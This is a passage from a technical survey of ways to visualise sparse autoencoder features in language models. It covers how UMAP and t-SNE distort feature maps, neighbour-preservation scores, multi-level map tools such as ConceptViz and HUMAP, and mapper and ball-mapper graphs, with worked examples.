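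Dictionaries come close to this case because most pairs of decoder vectors are nearly at right angles, and all pairs of equal-length vectors at right angles are the same distance apart. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), a study of two models trained on single-cell data, applied UMAP to decoder vectors and got structureless clouds of points. The paper attributes this to the near-right angles, citing an average cosine similarity of 0.0007, and instead draws the co-activation network, using a layout that pulls linked features together.

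That average is weak evidence for the explanation. If 4,000 features formed 400 groups of ten, with a cosine similarity of 0.5 within each group and 0 between groups, UMAP should find the groups easily. Yet the average similarity would be only about 0.001, because each feature shares a group with just 9 of the other 3,999. Whether UMAP finds groups depends on how similar each feature is to its nearest neighbours, and the shapeless clouds suggest that in these two models they were not very similar.

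A projection can also turn a near-uniform set of points into clusters. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) constructs a dataset in which all the distances are almost equal and t-SNE still draws two clear clusters. In a second example, the data split easily into two groups except for one badly placed point, and t-SNE draws a single blob. In another, a third of the points are outliers, and t-SNE places them inside two neat clusters. These are deliberately constructed worst cases. Earlier work proved that t-SNE preserves round, well-separated clusters, so the map will show clusters of that kind if they exist, but it may also show clusters that are not in the data.

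### False neighbours, torn neighbourhoods and overplotting

A false neighbour is a feature that is close on the map but not in the original space. A torn neighbourhood is a group of features that are close in the original space but far apart on the map. Both can occur because a plane has too little room. For example, Anthropic's broad "San Francisco" feature split into eleven narrower ones. If each of these is at least as far from each of the other ten as it is from the broad feature, a plane can't preserve the arrangement, because at most six points can surround a centre in this way. The projection has to either squeeze the eleven together, which creates false neighbours, or move some of them away, which tears the neighbourhood.

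Li and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving UMAP with Geometric and Topological Priors*, trace some tears to an earlier stage. Where a thin strand of points connects two larger groups, slightly overestimating the distances along it can break the links, and the groups then drift apart on the map. Their version of UMAP strengthens a link that looks like a bottleneck if the points at either end have enough neighbours in common. If they don't, it treats the link as noise and nearly removes it. They report less tearing than with standard UMAP on synthetic and real data.

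An expected cluster can therefore be missing from a map because the neighbour network lacks it or because the layout lost it. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) proposes two scores for the network alone, which need labels for the points but no map. Precision is the share of a point's total link weight that goes to points with the same label. Recall measures how many of the points with that label it links to. If a base64 feature has links of weight 1, 0.5 and 0.3, and only the last goes to a feature of another kind, its precision is 1.5/1.8, or 0.83. If there are ten other base64 features, its recall is 0.2 by a simple count, because it links to two of them. More neighbours tend to raise recall and lower precision, so a researcher can use the scores to choose `n_neighbors` without judging maps by eye. If the scores are good and the cluster is still missing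 from the map, the layout lost it.

Overplotting happens when dots cover one another. A window of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has one pixel per feature for a dictionary of a million features, but only one for every twelve of the 12 million live features in Anthropic's largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. Where coloured dots overlap, the reader sees the colour of the one the software drew last. Transparent dots and density shading show where features are crowded but not which features they are. Zooming in helps, and some tools make a new projection for each level of detail.

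### Gaps, cluster sizes and long distances

In a UMAP plot, a wide gap is only weak evidence of a big difference, and a large cluster is only weak evidence of a varied subject, though readers naturally make both inferences.

Long distances have almost no influence on the layout. With the default curve, moving two unlinked dots from 0.5 to 1 apart reduces their contribution to the sum by about 0.66, while moving them from 10 to 20 apart reduces it by about 0.007. Once two clusters are well separated, the distance between them in the layout hardly reflects their distance in the original space. It depends instead on where the dots started and on the overall balance between attraction and repulsion.

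The sharpness of the gaps depends partly on the step size. Islam and Fleischer found that a step meant to bring two linked dots together can push them apart. At the full step size, this happens when the dots are less than 1.07 apart, because each one overshoots the other. Shrinking the steps during the run removes the effect. When they kept the step size constant, the average distance between neighbours on the map rose from 0.56 to 1.71 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and from 0.39 to 1.52 for Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures). The clusters became fuzzy, although the data and the neighbour network had not changed.

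Cluster size is misleading because UMAP rescales every neighbourhood. Poorna and Cicerone (2026) tested this in *ScaleMAP* with artificial shapes. They made three round clouds with the same number of points but increasing spread, and UMAP drew them all at the same size. They also made three crosses of equal size with increasing numbers of points, and UMAP drew them at sizes proportional to the number of points. The area of a cluster on a feature map is therefore a rough guide to how many features it contains, but a poor one to how much they differ.

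UMAP can also hide thin connections. In data on 264,824 human immune cells, Poorna and Cicerone looked for two known bridges between cell types, one of them between B cells and T cells. UMAP showed neither with 10, 15, 30 or 60 neighbours. If a few features in a dictionary linked two subjects, a UMAP map could easily hide that link.

There are two ways to put density back. DensMAP adds a penalty for getting the density wrong, which competes with UMAP's own forces. Poorna and Cicerone's ScaleMAP instead divides each distance on the map by a typical neighbour distance in the original space, and otherwise leaves UMAP's objective alone. They compared the three on Fashion-MNIST:

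| Method | True nearest neighbours kept | Disconnected points | Fit to original density (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMAP | 13.3% | 0.11% | 0.05 |
| DensMAP | 7.0% | 3.48% | 0.58 |
| ScaleMAP | 14.3% | 0.19% | 0.51 |

The second column is the share of a point's 15 nearest neighbours in the original space that are also among its 15 nearest on the map. A point is disconnected if none of its 100 nearest neighbours in the original space are among its 100 nearest on the map. ScaleMAP looks like the better choice here, but showing the true density can make overplotting worse. On bone-marrow data, a large share of the cells collapsed into a clump visible only at 300 times magnification.

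Clusters can also change from one run to the next. In *ibUMAP*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran UMAP five times on the same measurements of 56,962 cells and applied HDBSCAN to each map. The maps looked alike, with a typical correlation of 0.94 between the distances on any two of them. But about 21% of the cells typically changed cluster between two runs, and the number of clusters ranged from 37 to 45. Fixing the random seed made all five runs identical, but it doesn't make a map more accurate.

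### Trustworthiness and continuity

Two scores measure how well a projection keeps neighbours. Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours. For n points and neighbourhoods of size k, it is

`T(k) = 1 − 2 / (n k (2n − 3k − 1)) × Σ (r(i,j) − k)`

where the sum runs over every point j that is among the k nearest to i on the map but not in the original space, and r(i,j) is j's true rank among i's neighbours. A false neighbour that is really the 500th nearest therefore costs far more than one that just misses the top k.

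Suppose there are six points and k = 1. Five have the correct nearest neighbour on the map, but the sixth point's nearest neighbour on the map is its fourth-nearest in the original space. The sum is 4 − 1 = 3, the factor in front is 2/(6 × 1 × 8) = 1/24, and the trustworthiness is 1 − 3/24 = 0.875.

Continuity penalises tears, using the trustworthiness formula with the two spaces swapped. The sum runs over true neighbours that are missing from the map neighbourhood, and r is each one's rank on the map. If the sixth point's true nearest neighbour is the second-nearest on the map, continuity is 1 − 1/24, or 0.958.

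Both scores run from 0 to 1, but a random arrangement of dots gets about 0.5. In large datasets, they can also be high when the closest neighbours are wrong. For example, if each feature's 15 nearest dots in a map of 16,384 features are all false neighbours with an average true rank of 200, the trustworthiness at k = 15 is still 1 − 2 × 185/32,722, or 0.989. A rank of 200 out of 16,384 is in the top 1.3%, so the score is a fair guide to whether a feature is in the right region, but a poor one to whether the dots next to it are its true nearest neighbours.

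The share of true neighbours kept is better for that purpose, and it is usually much lower. On Fashion-MNIST, UMAP kept 13.3% of true neighbours, or about two in 15. Across 66 datasets, Chen and colleagues report medians between 34% and 38% for three UMAP-family methods run on graphics processors.

Van der Hoorn and colleagues also point out that it is unclear whether the k in the standard scores should match `n_neighbors` or the perplexity, and that a different choice of k can change the result. The scores are useful for comparing two projections of the same data but hard to interpret for a single projection.

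### How the methods compare

Studies disagree about whether UMAP or t-SNE is more faithful. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) projected a language model's final-layer activations on arithmetic problems and measured trustworthiness with 50 neighbours. PCA scored 0.863, t-SNE 0.991 and UMAP 0.995. *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* also found UMAP consistently better than t-SNE and PCA on collections of simulation data. But *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) generally found higher trustworthiness and continuity for t-SNE than for UMAP on five datasets.

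In that study, the researchers also changed the data slightly to test how stable the scores were. t-SNE's scores fell more sharply on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts. When the researchers drew repeated samples from the data, UMAP's distances varied much more than t-SNE's, even though the average trustworthiness was similar. A single score from a single run can hide this instability.

Chen and colleagues' ibUMAP makes UMAP more stable, but it preserves neighbourhoods slightly less well. It replaces the randomly chosen repulsions with a calculation that covers all the points at once. On 58 of 66 datasets, the arrangement of neighbours was more consistent between runs than with the standard software. In a controlled comparison on 59 datasets, the share of neighbours kept fell by about 0.02 on average and trustworthiness by 0.005. The extra stability did not extend to clusters, and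 on the cell data 22% of the cells still changed cluster between runs.

These comparisons used images, text, simulations, cells and artificial shapes, and none appears to have scored a projection of SAE features. The arithmetic study is the closest, but activations on a narrow set of sums probably lie near a simple, low-dimensional shape, which is much easier to flatten than a dictionary of nearly perpendicular directions. Its score of 0.995 therefore doesn't show how well UMAP would do on a dictionary. Anyone who publishes a feature map could report its trustworthiness, continuity and share of neighbours kept, so that readers know how far to rely on it.

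### Maps as a source of hypotheses

People who use projections despite all this mostly defend them as a way to find ideas worth testing. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that detect suicidal thoughts in text, applies UMAP to SAE decoder vectors to see how risk-related features are arranged and whether extra training data changes the arrangement. It describes the maps as exploratory and qualitative and does not use them to define groups of features.

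This defence works well for false neighbours because they are easy to catch. If two features look close on the map, a researcher can calculate the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors almost instantly, so a false neighbour wastes only a few seconds. Poorna and Cicerone checked their bridges in a similar way, by drawing lines on the map from each point in a bridge to its two nearest neighbours in the original space.

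The maps also helped change the Anthropic group's view of how features are arranged. Before 2023, the group expected features to repel one another and spread out evenly. The clusters in their dictionaries persuaded them that this view was incomplete, and they proposed that features with similar effects on the model's output have similar directions. Later researchers could test that idea without a map.

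The defence is weaker for tears and hidden structure, because researchers have no reason to check for a pattern they can't see on the map. For a researcher who already has a feature in mind, a list of its nearest neighbours works better, because it involves no projection and contains no false neighbours. The map is more useful for finding things the researcher wasn't looking for. Viewing several maps with different seeds and settings helps with this, since a group that one layout hides may stand out in another.

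## Maps with several levels of detail

A map with several levels of detail reduces overplotting by showing a few hundred items first and letting the reader open any part that looks interesting. Such maps differ mainly in how they represent a group of features at the top level, which may be by an average, a few keywords or one feature from the group.

### Averages over grid cells

Researchers made maps of this kind for image networks before they trained SAEs on large language models. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, mapped InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into classes such as "seashore" and "fireboat". They ran a million images through it, took the activation vector at one random spot in each, and used UMAP to place the million vectors on a plane. They then laid a grid over the plane, averaged the vectors in each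 cell, and generated a picture that would produce roughly that average inside the network. They labelled each cell with the class it most supported. On the map of one middle layer, the pictures going down from the top left show animal heads, then fur, legs, bare ground, sand and finally water.

The points in an activation atlas are activations, not learned features. Each one records everything a layer computed about one patch of one image, which usually involves many features. A crowded area in an atlas therefore means that something is common in the images, whereas on a feature map it means that the SAE has many features for a subject, even if they are rarely active.

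Averaging also works better for activations than for features. If 100 decoder vectors are at right angles to one another, their average has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with each of them, so a picture of the average would represent none of them well.

The size of the cells also affects what the map shows. If a cell holds 95 vectors for fur and five for lettering, the average will look like fur. Carter and colleagues compare choosing a cell size to choosing a bin size for a histogram, and warn that the wrong size can hide important features. In some of their maps the cells shrink as the reader zooms in, so the lettering may become visible.

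The grid divides the flat map rather than the original space, so a cell can also average false neighbours. Clustering the original vectors would avoid this. The group tried several clustering methods, including k-means, but found the pictures subjectively worse and harder to interpret. A grid also keeps everything in place when the reader zooms. The group left the choice between grids and clustering as an open problem.

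### Groups with keywords

Maps of SAE features can use words instead of generated pictures. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) present *ConceptViz*, an interactive system for finding the features that match a concept, reading about them and testing what they do. They demonstrate it on Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, each with 16,384 features. An embedding model turns each feature's explanation into a vector of 3,072 numbers, and UMAP uses these vectors to place the features on a plane.

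ConceptViz then groups the features by agglomerative clustering. Every feature starts as a group of its own, and the program repeatedly merges two groups. Ward's rule picks the merger that adds least to the spread within groups. For groups A and B with centres c_A and c_B, the addition is

`|A| |B| / (|A| + |B|) × ‖c_A − c_B‖²`

where |A| is the number of features in A. Merging two groups of 1,000 features whose centres are 1 apart adds 500, while merging two groups of ten at the same distance adds 5. Ward's rule therefore tends to produce groups of similar size. It also tends to absorb small families, because attaching a pair of features to a group of 1,000 at that distance adds only about 2.

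The system uses three levels with 10, 30 and 90 groups, averaging about 1,640, 550 and 180 features per group. If all three levels come from the same sequence of mergers, each smaller group lies wholly inside one larger group. Li, Wen and colleagues don't specify whether they cluster the full embeddings or the positions on the plane. Clustering the positions would carry the projection's errors into the groups.

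To label a group, ConceptViz treats all its explanations as one long document and scores each word by class-based TF-IDF:

`score(t, c) = f(t,c) / N(c) × log(|C| / n(t))`

Here f(t,c) is the number of times word t occurs in group c, N(c) is the number of words in the group, |C| is the number of groups, and n(t) is the number of groups that contain the word. The first factor is larger for words that are common in the group, and the second is larger for words that are absent from other groups. After filtering out stock words, the system uses the five highest-scoring words as the label.

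Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, introduced class-based TF-IDF to label topics in collections of documents, but with a different second factor:

`log(1 + A / f(t))`

where A is the average number of words per group and f(t) is the word's total count across all groups. The choice can change the label. Suppose there are ten groups of 1,000 words each. The table scores three words for one of these groups, using natural logarithms and dividing the word's count by 1,000 in both formulas.

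| Word | Uses in this group | Uses in each other group | ConceptViz formula | Grootendorst's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plant | 40 | 1 | 0 | 0.123 |
| references | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0.059 |
| photosynthesis | 2 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.012 |

The ConceptViz formula gives "plant" a score of zero because the word occurs at least once in every group, even though 40 of its 49 uses are in this one. With ten groups of about 1,640 explanations each, this could happen to many ordinary words. Grootendorst's formula puts "plant" first, but it scores "references" above "photosynthesis", so it relies more on the filter for stock words. The problem with the ConceptViz formula may be small in practice, since the labels that Li, Wen and colleagues report include plain ones such as "scientific", "sports" and "food".

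ConceptViz also uses hexagonal binning to avoid drawing thousands of dots. It divides the plane into equal hexagons and groups the features in each. All six neighbours of a hexagon are equally far away, whereas the diagonal neighbours in a square grid are 41% further away than the others. The display switches between the three levels as the reader zooms.

If each level had its own colours, the reader would lose track of which small group came from which large one. ConceptViz therefore gives each smaller group a hue close to its parent's:

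`h_child = (h_parent + Δh) mod 1`

Hues run in a circle from 0 to 1, both of which are red, and Δh is a small random shift. A parent with hue 0.98 and a shift of 0.05 gives a child with hue 0.03, which is still red. The system also varies the lightness and keeps any two groups on the same level a minimum distance apart in colour. This is difficult with 90 groups, because if ten parents divide the circle equally and each has nine children, neighbouring hues are only 4 degrees apart out of 360. Readers have to tell these groups apart mainly by lightness, and will probably need the labels as well.

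### Landmarks and their regions

The keywords that summarise a group may not all fit any single feature in it. Concept Explorer, the system that Marcílio-Jr and Eler built for their SmolLM2 map, instead represents each group by a real feature, called a landmark. It uses *HUMAP*, a multi-level version of UMAP that Marcílio-Jr, Eler and colleagues (2021) developed for high-dimensional data in general.

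HUMAP begins by linking each feature to its nearest neighbours, with the same weights as UMAP. It then turns the weights p into probabilities:

`T(i→j) = p(i→j) / Σ_m p(i→m)`

where the sum runs over the neighbours of i. A feature whose four neighbours have weights of 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16 gets probabilities of 0.50, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.08. A random walk starts at a feature and repeatedly moves to a neighbour with these probabilities. By default, HUMAP starts ten walks of ten steps from every feature and counts where they end. The features with the most visits become the landmarks, and the user decides how many to keep.

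Landmarks therefore tend to be neighbours of many other features. Marcílio-Jr and colleagues tried other rules first. Choosing landmarks from the densest areas worked only for evenly distributed data, and using density to set each point's probability of being chosen picked too many points in sparse areas.

To arrange the landmarks on a map, HUMAP needs a measure of how far apart they are. It starts another set of walks from each feature that is not a landmark. When a walk reaches a landmark, HUMAP adds the starting feature to that landmark's neighbourhood. HUMAP treats two landmarks as similar if their neighbourhoods share many features.

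The paper on Concept Explorer and the original paper use different names for the result. Marcílio-Jr and Eler record the neighbourhoods in a matrix R of ones and zeros, with a column for each landmark, and define landmark "similarities" as

`S = 1 − RᵀR / max(RᵀR)`

Each entry of RᵀR is the number of features that two neighbourhoods share, and the largest entry is the size of the largest neighbourhood. If that size is 100 and two landmarks share 40 features, S is 0.6. S is 1 if they share none and 0 if both have the same 100 features, so it measures dissimilarity. The original paper defines similarity as the shared count divided by the size of the largest neighbourhood, and subtracts it from 1 to get a dissimilarity for the UMAP weights. Both papers use the same calculation, but the later one wrongly calls S a similarity. Anyone who took that name literally would draw a map that pulls together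 landmarks that share no features.

Dividing by the size of the largest neighbourhood also raises S between landmarks with small neighbourhoods. If the largest has 200 features, two landmarks whose neighbourhoods consist of the same ten features have an S of 0.95. UMAP's rescaling should undo much of this.

HUMAP can repeat these steps to produce ever smaller sets of landmarks. UMAP draws the top level first. When the reader selects some landmarks, HUMAP draws the features from the level below that lie in their regions of influence. These regions do not overlap, although the neighbourhoods that determine S can. HUMAP assigns each feature to a landmark among its neighbours or, if there is none, to a landmark that already represents one of its neighbours. If neither exists, it follows links through the graph until it finds a landmark, however far away.

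The landmarks start at their old positions on the new map and move at only 1% of the usual rate, which makes it easier to see where the new features belong. HSNE, an earlier multi-level method, lays out each level afresh, so groups can change places when the reader zooms in. However, Marcílio-Jr and colleagues got better scores for long-range distances when they let the landmarks move freely.

HUMAP was tested on four datasets of 20,000 to 70,000 points. For handwritten digits, its top level reflected the original long-range distances better than UMAP or HSNE did. For pictures of clothing, the difference from UMAP was not statistically significant. On a dataset of embryonic cells, HSNE kept many more of the nearest neighbours than HUMAP did. None of the datasets consisted of SAE features.

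### The SmolLM2 map

Marcílio-Jr and Eler mapped 36,864 features from the MLP in layer 27 of SmolLM2. The contexts behind the features' explanations come from about 1.7 million sentences. The top level of the map shows landmarks as circles, sized by their region of influence. Selecting a circle opens the landmark's explanation and contexts, and the reader can annotate a region, merge it with others or project it again.

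In a cluster of punctuation features, the researchers found one feature for full stops and ellipses and another for a wider range of sentence boundaries. They then selected a small region within the cluster and found features for dashes and for the boundaries of lists. Their appendix gives 17 explanations from the punctuation cluster, at least four of which describe little more than the full stop at the end of a sentence. The features with these similar explanations could be near-duplicates, or they could differ in ways that GPT5-mini missed. The map can't distinguish between these possibilities, but the features' contexts or decoder vectors might.

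A second example starts from a landmark with 20 features in its region. Projecting the region again put programming tokens and decorative symbols on the left, placeholder markers at the top right and list separators at the bottom right. The placeholder group probably reflects the brackets in GPT5-mini's prompt, which 16 of the 21 explanations labelled "Markers" in the appendix describe. The new projection therefore revealed a real pattern in the explanations, but probably not one in SmolLM2.

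In both examples, a reader can get from a broad group to a specific feature in a few steps. The researchers chose the examples themselves and did not test whether this is quicker or more complete than a text search for "dash" or "list marker".

The case is also small for a system intended to handle millions of features. If each landmark stands for 20 features, as in the marker example, a single level of landmarks reduces 36,864 features to about 1,800. The 12 million live features in Anthropic's largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would need three levels to reach 1,500. A reader would then have to pick the right landmark three times to reach a given feature. With an 80% chance of success at each level, the reader would find the feature about half the time.

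### What "rare" means on the map

One of the three questions behind the design of Concept Explorer is "What are the rarest concepts?" The system offers three signals to help answer it: a dot's distance from any dense group, the size of a landmark's region of influence, and the similarity between explanations, which helps filter out near-duplicates. All three come from the text of the explanations. The system stores each feature's explanation, embedding, contexts and number, but not how often the feature is active, so "rare" means that few other features have a similar explanation.

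That is different from being seldom active. The feature that Marcílio-Jr and Eler present as rare responds to dashes and list markers, which are common in ordinary text and which they describe as frequent enough to occur throughout the dataset. Conversely, a feature for one London borough might be active on one token in a million, but its explanation would resemble those of many other place-name features, so it would sit in a crowded part of the map. Feature splitting makes such cases common because it produces narrow features with similar explanations.

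The signals are not fully reliable even as measures of isolation. An oddly worded explanation can make a feature look isolated when it has close relatives elsewhere on the map, and UMAP can hide the gap around a feature that really is isolated. The size of a region depends partly on how many landmarks the user asked for. The map also shows the best-connected features first. A feature that is not among the nearest neighbours of any other can't become a landmark through the random walks, because no walk can end there. It will be missing from the upper levels, and a reader will find it only by opening the region that contains it.

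*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that lists each feature's activation rate, which is the percentage of texts in which the feature is active on at least one token. The tool also shows a histogram of the rates for all features. The paper's main example is a model that sorts news articles by topic. The sparse autoencoder for this model has 6,144 features, eight of which are active on each token.

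A feature could look rare when counted by token and fairly common when counted by article, so the unit of text needs to be stated with the rate. The average feature in that SAE is active on 8/6,144 of tokens, or 0.13%. If its activations were spread at random, it would be active somewhere in about 6% of 50-token articles.

Marcílio-Jr and Eler had already run the model on a large body of text to collect contexts, so they could have counted activations in the same pass. Colouring the map by activation rate would let a reader distinguish features that rarely activate from those that merely have unusual explanations.

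### Features that belong to two families

A tree has only one place for each feature, but many features could belong in two. In the SmolLM2 appendix, features 3228 and 26417 both respond to list markers in medical text, but they are grouped under "Section boundary". A reader exploring medicine could easily miss them, since that label doesn't indicate any connection to medicine.

The same happens in ConceptViz. When a user looked for features related to "plant", the matches were spread over several regions of the map. To reach one explained as "references to plants and plant-related topics", the user went from a scientific region through groups about food to one about the environment. A reader with only the labels might well have started elsewhere, though each step makes sense afterwards. The user didn't have to rely on the tree because the system had highlighted the matching features.

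That feature may also belong to a second family. One of the texts that strongly activated it used "plant" to mean a factory. Its explanation mentions only vegetation, so grouping features by their explanations could not place it near industry.

A detector's second role can affect what a model does. Carter and colleagues found a detector in InceptionV1 that responds both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified it as a great white shark. They tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 images, and the network's answer changed to the intended class in about two cases out of five. The label on the detector's cell was related to balls, so a reader relying on it would not have thought of sharks. The researchers found the connection by comparing the activations that support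 each of the two classes, where the detector also appeared under "great white shark".

HUMAP already has some of the information needed to show that a feature belongs to more than one group. Random walks from one feature can reach several landmarks, and HUMAP then counts the feature towards the neighbourhood of each. It assigns each feature to a single landmark only when it defines the regions for drill-down. An interface could instead list a feature under every landmark that its walks often reach, though some features would then appear more than once.

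Soft clustering, another option, gives each point a degree of membership in every group, so a feature for list markers in medical text might be 60% punctuation and 40% medicine. Grootendorst uses HDBSCAN because it can treat documents that fit no topic as outliers instead of forcing them into one. Ward's method has no outlier category, so it puts every unusual feature in some group, and the feature influences that group's label only if its words are common there.

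A tool can also let categories overlap instead of arranging them in a tree. *SAE Semantic Explorer*, the tool in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (2025), starts with a prepared list of concepts sorted into categories. For each concept, it retrieves the features whose similarity to that concept is above 0.5, a threshold the user can change, so one feature can belong to several categories. When the user pins a category, the tool sorts the others by how many features they share with it. If the list contained both medicine and punctuation, a user who pinned medicine could see that the two overlap, then select punctuation to highlight the shared features in a separate colour.

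## Graphs of overlapping neighbourhoods

A researcher can sort features into overlapping groups in their original space and draw a graph of the groups, instead of giving each feature a position on a plane. Each group becomes a node, and an edge joins two nodes if their groups share a feature. These graphs come from topology, which studies the properties of a shape that survive stretching and bending, such as its number of pieces and holes. To a topologist, a circle and an ellipse are the same, but the digit 8 is different because it has two holes.

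### Covers and nerves

A cover of a set is a collection of subsets that together contain every member of the set. The nerve of a cover records how the subsets overlap. It has a point for each subset, an edge for each pair with a member in common, a filled triangle for each trio with a member in common, and so on. Most drawings show only the points and edges.

Suppose three arcs cover a circle and each overlaps the next a little. No part of the circle lies in all three, so the nerve is an empty triangle, which has a hole like the circle. If only two arcs cover the circle, overlapping at both ends, the nerve is a single edge, which has no hole.

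The nerve theorem guarantees that a nerve has the same pieces and holes as the original shape if the subsets are open and every overlap is contractible, meaning that it can shrink to a single point without tearing. The two arcs fail the second condition because they overlap in two separate stretches. *Latent Space Topology Evolution in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Paluzo-Hidalgo, 2025) relies on the theorem to study the layers of small networks.

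A dictionary is a finite set of points, not a continuous shape, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a graph of its features has the right pieces and holes. *Exact and Approximate Range Queries in Ball Mapper* (2026) therefore treats such a graph only as a summary of which groups overlap.

### Classic mapper

Mapper, which dates from 2007, builds a cover using a function, called the filter or lens, that gives every point a number. In *TopoAct*, Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) illustrate the method with points scattered around a circle, using distance from the lowest point as the lens. They divide the range of this distance into three intervals, each overlapping the next by 30%, and cluster the points in each interval separately.

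The interval of short distances contains one cluster, at the bottom of the circle. The middle interval contains two, on the left and right sides, and the interval of long distances contains one, at the top. These four clusters are the nodes of the graph. A point in the overlap between two intervals belongs to a cluster in each, and an edge joins any two clusters that share a point. The graph is a loop of four nodes.

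The loop might not have appeared with a different lens. Every point on a perfect circle is equally far from the centre, so using this distance as the lens would put all the points in one interval and produce a single node.

The user also chooses the number of intervals, their overlap and the clustering program. *Ball mapper* (Dłotko, 2019) describes choosing these settings well as the main skill in using mapper. Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2025), in *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains*, varied the settings on a language model's activations. With 10 or 20 intervals, distinct regions merged, and with 80 or 90 the graph broke into many small pieces. Too little overlap also broke up the graph, while an overlap above 50% put so many points in two intervals that spurious edges appeared. They chose 40 intervals and 30% overlap after inspecting the graphs.

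A lens is harder to choose for SAE features than for activations. Rathore and colleagues used vector length as the lens for activations, but many SAEs fix all decoder vectors at length 1. For those SAEs, that lens would give every feature the same value, and Mapper would reduce to ordinary clustering.

### Ball mapper

Dłotko's ball mapper needs no lens. The user chooses a measure of distance and a radius ε, and the program goes through the points in order. Whenever it reaches a point that is not yet in any ball, it makes that point the centre of a new ball, which contains every point within ε of it, including points already in other balls. Each ball is a node, and an edge joins two balls if they share a data point, but not if they overlap only in empty space.

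For example, six features might have decoder vectors that lie in one plane, at angles of 0°, 10°, 20°, 60°, 70° and 80°. The cosine distance between two vectors is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. This is 0.015 for vectors 10° apart, 0.060 for 20° and 0.234 for 40°.

At ε = 0.02, a ball reaches about 11° to either side of its centre. The first ball, centred at 0°, contains the vectors at 0° and 10°. The next uncovered vector is at 20°, and its ball contains the vectors at 10° and 20°. Both balls contain the vector at 10°, so an edge connects them. An edge also connects the balls centred at 60° and 80°, which share the vector at 70°. The graph has four nodes in two separate pieces.

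At ε = 0.25, a ball reaches about 41°. The ball centred at 0° now contains the vectors at 0°, 10° and 20°. The next centre is 60°, and its ball contains the three vectors there and the one at 20°. The two balls share that vector, so the graph is connected.

| Radius ε | Balls, with the vectors each contains | Edges | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | each vector in a ball of its own | 0 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 0° (0°, 10°); 20° (10°, 20°); 60° (60°, 70°); 80° (70°, 80°) | 2 | 2 |
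| 0.10 | 0° (0°, 10°, 20°); 60° (60°, 70°, 80°) | 0 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0° (0°, 10°, 20°); 60° (20°, 60°, 70°, 80°) | 1 | 1 |

Whether the two families of features are connected therefore depends on the radius, and it can also depend on the order of the list. Suppose ε is still 0.25 but the vector at 80° comes second. Its ball contains the vectors at 60°, 70° and 80° but not the one at 20°, which is 60° away. Every vector is now in a ball, so the program stops with two nodes and no edge. This is a weakness, because the order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary. *Mapper-type algorithms for complex data and relations* (2021) recommends computing the graph for a range of settings and several orderings of the data.

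*A Comprehensive Review of the Mapper Algorithm* (2025) lists as a key advantage that ball mapper has only one parameter, the ball radius ε. In a large dictionary, however, the graph is very sensitive to ε. For 16,384 random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, a ball of radius 0.90 would usually contain only its centre. At 0.93 it would contain about six other directions, at 0.95 about 130, and at 1.00 about 8,200, or half of them. Real features are more clustered than random directions, but most pairs are still nearly at right angles. A small increase in ε can therefore turn a set of isolated nodes into a densely connected graph.

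Dłotko's own experiments suggest the same problem. He placed 10,000 random points in cubes of two to ten dimensions and counted each node's neighbours in the graph. In low dimensions, the average number of neighbours stayed roughly constant over a wide range of radii, but this range narrowed as the dimension grew.

### Following the graph as the radius grows

One way to address this problem is to use many radii. Dłotko's multi-scale version chooses the centres at the smallest radius, then keeps them fixed while enlarging their balls. A growing ball never loses points, so edges can appear but not disappear. In the example, the centres chosen at ε = 0.02 are at 0°, 20°, 60° and 80°. The two pieces join at ε = 0.234, when the ball at 20° first includes the vector at 60°.

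The choice of centres still matters. If the list had begun with 10° and 70°, these would have been the only centres, and their balls would have shared no vector until ε reached 0.357. Dłotko limits this effect by guaranteeing that the balls of radius 2ε around the centres contain the ball of radius ε around every data point.

That guarantee depends on the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, and cosine distance breaks this rule. The cosine distance from 0° to 20° is 0.060, but the two steps from 0° to 10° and from 10° to 20° are 0.015 each, which adds up to only 0.030. Using the angle itself as the distance avoids the problem and keeps every feature's neighbours in the same order.

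Dey, Mémoli and Wang (2015), in *Multiscale Mapper*, did something similar for classic mapper. They use a series of covers in which every interval lies inside an interval of the next, wider cover. Each connected piece of the data at one level then lies inside a single piece at the next, which makes it possible to follow a node from level to level and record how long each loop lasts. They prove that, under certain conditions on how the covers widen, a small change to the lens or the covers changes this record only slightly. A single mapper graph comes with no such guarantee. (The argument applies to connected pieces of a continuous shape, and clusters from a program such as HDBSCAN don't always nest so neatly.)

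Persistent homology links every two points within a distance r of each other, without using centres or a lens, and fills in a triangle whenever three points are all linked. As r increases from zero, it records when each piece or hole appears and disappears. The six vectors start as six pieces, merge into two at 10°, and merge into one at 40°. There are therefore two groups for any r between 10° and 40°, and the user does not have to justify a particular choice of r.

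This gives researchers figures that they can use to compare two dictionaries, and that don't depend on how anyone draws the graph or orders the list. Small shifts in the points change the figures only slightly. But the figures do depend on the measure of distance, as Sekuloski, Kitanovski and colleagues (2026) stress in *Exploring the Potential of Topological Data Analysis for Explainable Large Language Models*, a review of 26 studies. They also don't show what the features in each piece are about, so researchers have to go back to a graph or a list to find out.

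### What loops can reveal

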